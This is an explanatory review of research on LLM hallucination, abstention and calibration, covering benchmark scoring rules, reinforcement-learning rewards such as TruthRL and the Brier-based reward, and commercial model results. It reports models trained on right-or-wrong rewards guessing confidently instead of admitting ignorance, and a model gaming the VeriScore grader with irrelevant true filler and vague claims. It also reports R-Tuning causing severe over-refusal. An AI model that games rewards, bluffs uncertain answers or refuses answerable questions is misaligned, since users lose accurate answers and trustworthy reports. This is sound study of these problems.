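If interference is the main cause, a model should be able to learn new facts without losing old ones. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model briefly on known facts and froze a copy of it. They then trained the original further on known and unknown facts together, penalising it for departing from the copy's predictions. The loss of known facts dropped from about 15 percentage points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as before.

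They repeated this with ordinary instruction data and a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Performance on known facts fell by 1.7 points instead of 7.4. An automatic judge preferred the model's replies in 52.3 per cent of comparisons, against 50.5 per cent for standard fine-tuning, so the writing did not get measurably worse. This method preserves knowledge, but it doesn't teach a model to decline questions about facts it never learned.

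### Why most tests reward a guess

Developers choose between versions of a model largely by test scores. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice on a test that gives points only for correct answers. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, while "I don't know" always scores zero.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA (science questions) and SWE-bench (repairing software). Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies from 1 to 10, and under its rating guide an admission of ignorance may score lower than a "fair" reply containing hallucinations. They therefore doubt that extra hallucination tests will help much, since a model that abstains would still lose points on all the other benchmarks.

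They propose that existing tests state a confidence target $t$ in their instructions. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering is then worthwhile if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p(1-t) > (1-p)\,t \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > t.$$

A target of 50 per cent gives a penalty of 1, 75 per cent gives 3, and 90 per cent gives 9. The first version of the paper misprints the penalty for 75 per cent as 2.

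In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, a small penalty for errors reverses the ranking of two models. With no penalty, o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini by 24 points to 22. With a penalty of $k$ points per error, their scores are $24 - 75k$ and $22 - 26k$, so gpt-5-thinking-mini is ahead once $k$ exceeds about 0.04, which corresponds to a confidence target of only 4 per cent. At a target of 50 per cent, the scores are -51 and -4, and a program that always abstained would beat both models by scoring zero.

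Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the target because the best amount of caution depends on it. If they don't, a bold model will outscore a cautious one only if the hidden penalty is small. A model given the target can adjust its caution, and testers can vary the target to check that it does. Some human exams, including India's JEE, already announce such penalties, and the American SAT used them in the past.

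The proof describes what a model should do to maximise its score, but it doesn't measure how strongly benchmarks influence the models that developers release. Experiments with training rewards test the incentive more directly because the score itself changes the model.

### What right-or-wrong rewards do to refusal

Developers commonly train reasoning models by rewarding only a correct final answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how this affects a model's replies to questions that have no answer. They had OpenAI's o3-mini make competition mathematics problems unsolvable, for example by deleting a necessary number. In a sample checked by hand, about 87 per cent of the alterations worked. In every prompt, they instructed the models they tested to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

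Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30 per cent of a separate set of unanswerable word problems before the training and 8 per cent afterwards. Refusal rates also fell in the other three models tested.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10 per cent of the training problems with unsolvable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The same model now refused 85 per cent of the unanswerable word problems. It also refused 99 per cent of a set of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9 per cent, although its training contained only mathematics.

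False answers therefore became much rarer on these questions, but accuracy fell on some solvable problems. It dropped from 90 to 85 per cent on school mathematics and from 57 to 50 per cent on 40 competition problems, but stayed at 72 per cent on another mathematics test. These figures don't separate new refusals from new errors. When half the training problems were unsolvable, the average accuracy of a related Qwen model dropped from about 55 to 45 per cent. All these tests required a final answer in a fixed format, so they don't measure writing quality.

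The 99 per cent figure is also less impressive than it looks, because a program that refused everything would score 100. The study's answerable questions were all mathematical, so it didn't measure how many answerable factual questions the model would refuse. A refusal on a solvable problem also earned no more than a wrong answer, even if the model couldn't solve it. The training teaches a model to recognise defective questions, but a question about Merivale's birthday is valid even if the model doesn't know the answer.

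### Giving "I don't know" its own score

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, addressed ignorance more directly by giving a correct answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer -1. This is the penalty for a confidence target of 50 per cent. Their training algorithm has the model write a group of answers to each question, and it makes an answer more likely if its reward $r_i$ is above the group's average. The strength of the change depends on the advantage

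$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose a group has two answers, "I don't know" and an invented date. Under a reward that gives -1 to everything except a correct answer, both get -1, so the model learns nothing from them. Under the three-way reward, the average is -0.5 and the abstention scores above it. If the group also contains two correct answers, the average rises to 0.25 and the abstention scores below it. Training therefore encourages abstention on questions the model mostly gets wrong and discourages it on those it mostly gets right, without anyone labelling what the model knows.

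The table gives average results on four sets of factual questions. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two from 100.

| Model | Reward used in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, from memory | No extra training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| | Right or wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| | Three-way | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with retrieved documents | No extra training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
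| | Right or wrong | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| | Three-way | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, from memory | No extra training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| | Right or wrong | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| | Three-way | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstention. When the models answered from memory, it also increased the share of wrong answers by about ten percentage points. This strongly supports Kalai and colleagues' argument that right-or-wrong scoring leads models to guess.

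With retrieved documents, Llama trained with the three-way reward gave 7.8 points fewer correct answers and 28.9 points fewer wrong ones than Llama trained with the right-or-wrong reward. It still gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than before training.

Wei and colleagues also varied the score for abstaining, $s$. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when $p - (1-p) > s$, or $p > (1+s)/2$, so each value of $s$ implies a confidence target. The next table gives Llama's results with retrieved documents on CRAG, the question set that supplied the training data.

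| Score for abstaining | Implied target | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the target from 25 to 50 per cent reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and correct answers by 1.1 points. Raising it to 75 per cent reduced wrong answers by a further 3.6 points, but correct answers by a further 6.1. An idealised memory has a comparable trade-off between accepting false claims and forgetting true ones.

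Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance. But they judge the results by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones, which is the same scoring rule they used to train the model with that reward. If a user values an abstention at half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 is slightly better, with 51.6 points against 49.2 for the model trained with 0.

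They also tested for over-refusal, which means declining questions that a model could have answered. One method they compared was R-Tuning, which resembles Gekhman and colleagues' relabelling and fine-tunes a model to reply "I don't know" to training questions it never gets right. Before R-Tuning on factual questions, the model solved 83.0 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. Afterwards, it solved 2.4 per cent and declined 91.3 per cent. The model trained with the three-way reward solved 84.6 per cent and declined 2.7 per cent. Teaching a model to abstain can therefore cause severe over-refusal, but it doesn't have to.

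The mathematics result is reassuring, but only about one other skill. The factual questions called for short answers, so we can infer little from the experiment about the length or quality of longer replies.

### Stating a confidence instead of abstaining

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to answer every question and state how confident it was. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

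$$R = c - (q-c)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts. For an answer with a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2.$$

This is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by giving its most probable answer and stating that probability honestly.

With a logarithmic penalty in place of the squared one, a deliberately wrong answer can earn more than an honest attempt. An honest answer with an even chance of being right has an expected reward of $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero gets 0.

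Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining information from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from many questions. With their reward, accuracy was 62.1 per cent, compared with 63.0 per cent under a right-or-wrong reward, but the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.03 instead of 0.37. On six other question sets, accuracy was slightly higher with their reward (56.2 against 53.9 per cent), and the gap was 0.21 instead of 0.46.

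In one version of the method, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 500 examples that included written analyses of uncertainty before training it on mathematics. Its accuracy on other subjects then dropped significantly, possibly because the fine-tuning made it lose earlier knowledge.

With this approach, the model still answers every question, and the number of wrong answers hardly changes. It still got about 38 per cent of the HotpotQA questions wrong. But a birthday given with 1 per cent confidence is not really presented as fact, so many of these errors would no longer count as hallucinations. Software could also hide answers below a chosen confidence. It would hide many correct answers too, because a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one only about 69 per cent of the time.

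The replies become longer because the model writes an analysis of its uncertainty after each answer. They may also read less naturally, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of a reply stating 1/365 certainty about a birthday. Work on such rewards continues with *RL-ARC* (2026), which also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

### Where the leading models stand

These training experiments used small models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests leading commercial models on factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all replies that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals.

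On 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 per cent. If $R$ is its percentage of correct answers and $W$ its percentage of wrong ones, then

$$R - W = 54, \qquad W = 0.11\,(100 - R),$$

which gives about 59 per cent correct and 5 per cent wrong. The same arithmetic works for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had a net score of 46 and the highest accuracy, 68 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro, from 2025, had an accuracy of 54 per cent and a rate of 88 per cent on the earlier version of the test.

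| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025, earlier question set) | 54% | 40% | 6% | 88% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

The shares in the first row are not directly comparable with the others, because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it. But this change is unlikely to explain the drop in the hallucination rate from 88 to 11 per cent. Removing a question that a model answered correctly lowers its accuracy but doesn't affect its hallucination rate, which is calculated only from the questions it failed to answer correctly.

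Fable gave a wrong answer to 69 per cent of the questions it didn't answer correctly, but only 22 per cent of all its replies were wrong. It also answered more questions correctly than Carbon. With a penalty of $k$ points per error, Carbon scores higher if $k$ exceeds about 0.54, which corresponds to a confidence target of 35 per cent. A user who can check suggestions quickly might reasonably prefer Fable.

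Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 per cent, but its net score was not among the top three. That score was therefore at most about 46, which means that Argon answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. It may have been able to answer fewer questions than Carbon, or it may have declined questions it could have answered. We can't tell which from the net score and the hallucination rate, because both treat a refusal the same way whether or not the model could have answered correctly. They don't measure writing quality either, and Artificial Analysis assesses communication style in a separate test.

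### Leaving claims out of long answers

Researchers can detect over-refusal by repeating the questions and forbidding the model to abstain. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, did this after training Qwen3-8B with a reward for avoiding false statements. On PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects, the trained model abstained on 55.2 per cent of questions. Wrong answers fell from 71.2 to 26.8 per cent of all questions, and correct ones from about 20 to 18 per cent. When the model had to answer, it got 20.6 per cent right, compared with 20.2 per cent before training, so training had not reduced its knowledge and it had withheld only a few correct answers by abstaining.

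They designed their method mainly to improve long answers, where a model can abstain by leaving out a claim and still write the rest. For each response, software searches web pages that the researchers collected for that prompt, and a second language model checks whether the response contradicts them. The reward is 1 if it finds no contradictions and 0 if it finds any, however many correct statements the response contains.

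Suppose a response contains $n$ claims and each independently passes the check with probability $p_i$. Its expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i.$$

An answer with twenty claims, each 95 per cent likely to pass, earns a reward only 36 per cent of the time. Removing a claim with a 50 per cent chance of passing doubles the expected reward, while removing one that is 99 per cent certain raises it by about 1 per cent, so the model gains most by cutting its weakest claims. But cutting a claim never lowers the reward, so the reward alone would favour an empty answer.

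Chen and colleagues counter this with a penalty, based on KL divergence, for moving away from the original model. When they set the penalty too low in one experiment, the model wrote short, uninformative replies and its writing scores dropped. Tripling the penalty prevented both problems.

With a suitable penalty, biographies written by Qwen3-8B shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely fell, from 8.8 to 8.6. Unsupported claims dropped from about 21 to 5 per biography, though they still made up more than a third of the remaining claims.

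Writing quality also changed little. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares a model's replies with those of a reference model, the trained model won 53.9 per cent of comparisons after an adjustment for length, compared with 54.7 per cent before training. Its replies were shorter. The average score over ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and programming was 62.2, compared with 61.6 before training. Scores were stable partly because the researchers stopped training if the score on any of these tests fell by more than 10 per cent.

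Other rewards did more damage. The table compares three, using the share of unsupported claims in two sets of long answers.

| Qwen3-8B trained with | Unsupported claims | AlpacaEval | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 61.9% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Reward for overall quality | 65.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Graded factuality score | 40.6% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| All-or-nothing factuality reward | 37.5% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

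The quality reward came from a language model that rated responses from 0 to 10. This reward increased unsupported claims, partly because the ratings depended more on detail than on accuracy. When Chen and colleagues corrected a factual error in one example, the rating rose by only 0.1.

The graded factuality score, VeriScore, gave partial credit based on how many claims the evidence supported. The model exploited it by adding true but irrelevant information and by replacing useful details with general statements that were hard to get wrong. The replies became more accurate but less useful, which resembles the loss Vempala feared. The all-or-nothing reward reduced unsupported claims further without that loss, so the loss came from how the graded score measured factuality. Both models in the study were small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and a preference score from a language model is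 only an approximate measure of prose quality.

Leaving out a claim can also hide the model's uncertainty. If the model answers "I don't know" when asked for Merivale's birthday, the reader knows that something is missing, but if a biography omits the date, the reader can't tell whether the model was unsure of it or considered it unimportant. That matters little for a birthday, but a list of a drug's side effects that omits the doubtful ones could mislead a patient. A short note that the list may be incomplete would be safer. Chen and colleagues' trained model did sometimes acknowledge uncertainty about particular facts in its long answers.

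Tests of long answers need to penalise omissions as well as falsehoods. Fan and colleagues' *HalluHard* checks the claims a model makes, so a model could lower its hallucination rate by making fewer claims. A test of legal work run by Artificial Analysis, with tasks from the legal AI company Harvey, penalises both. Judges grade each document against a list of criteria, and a document that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination.
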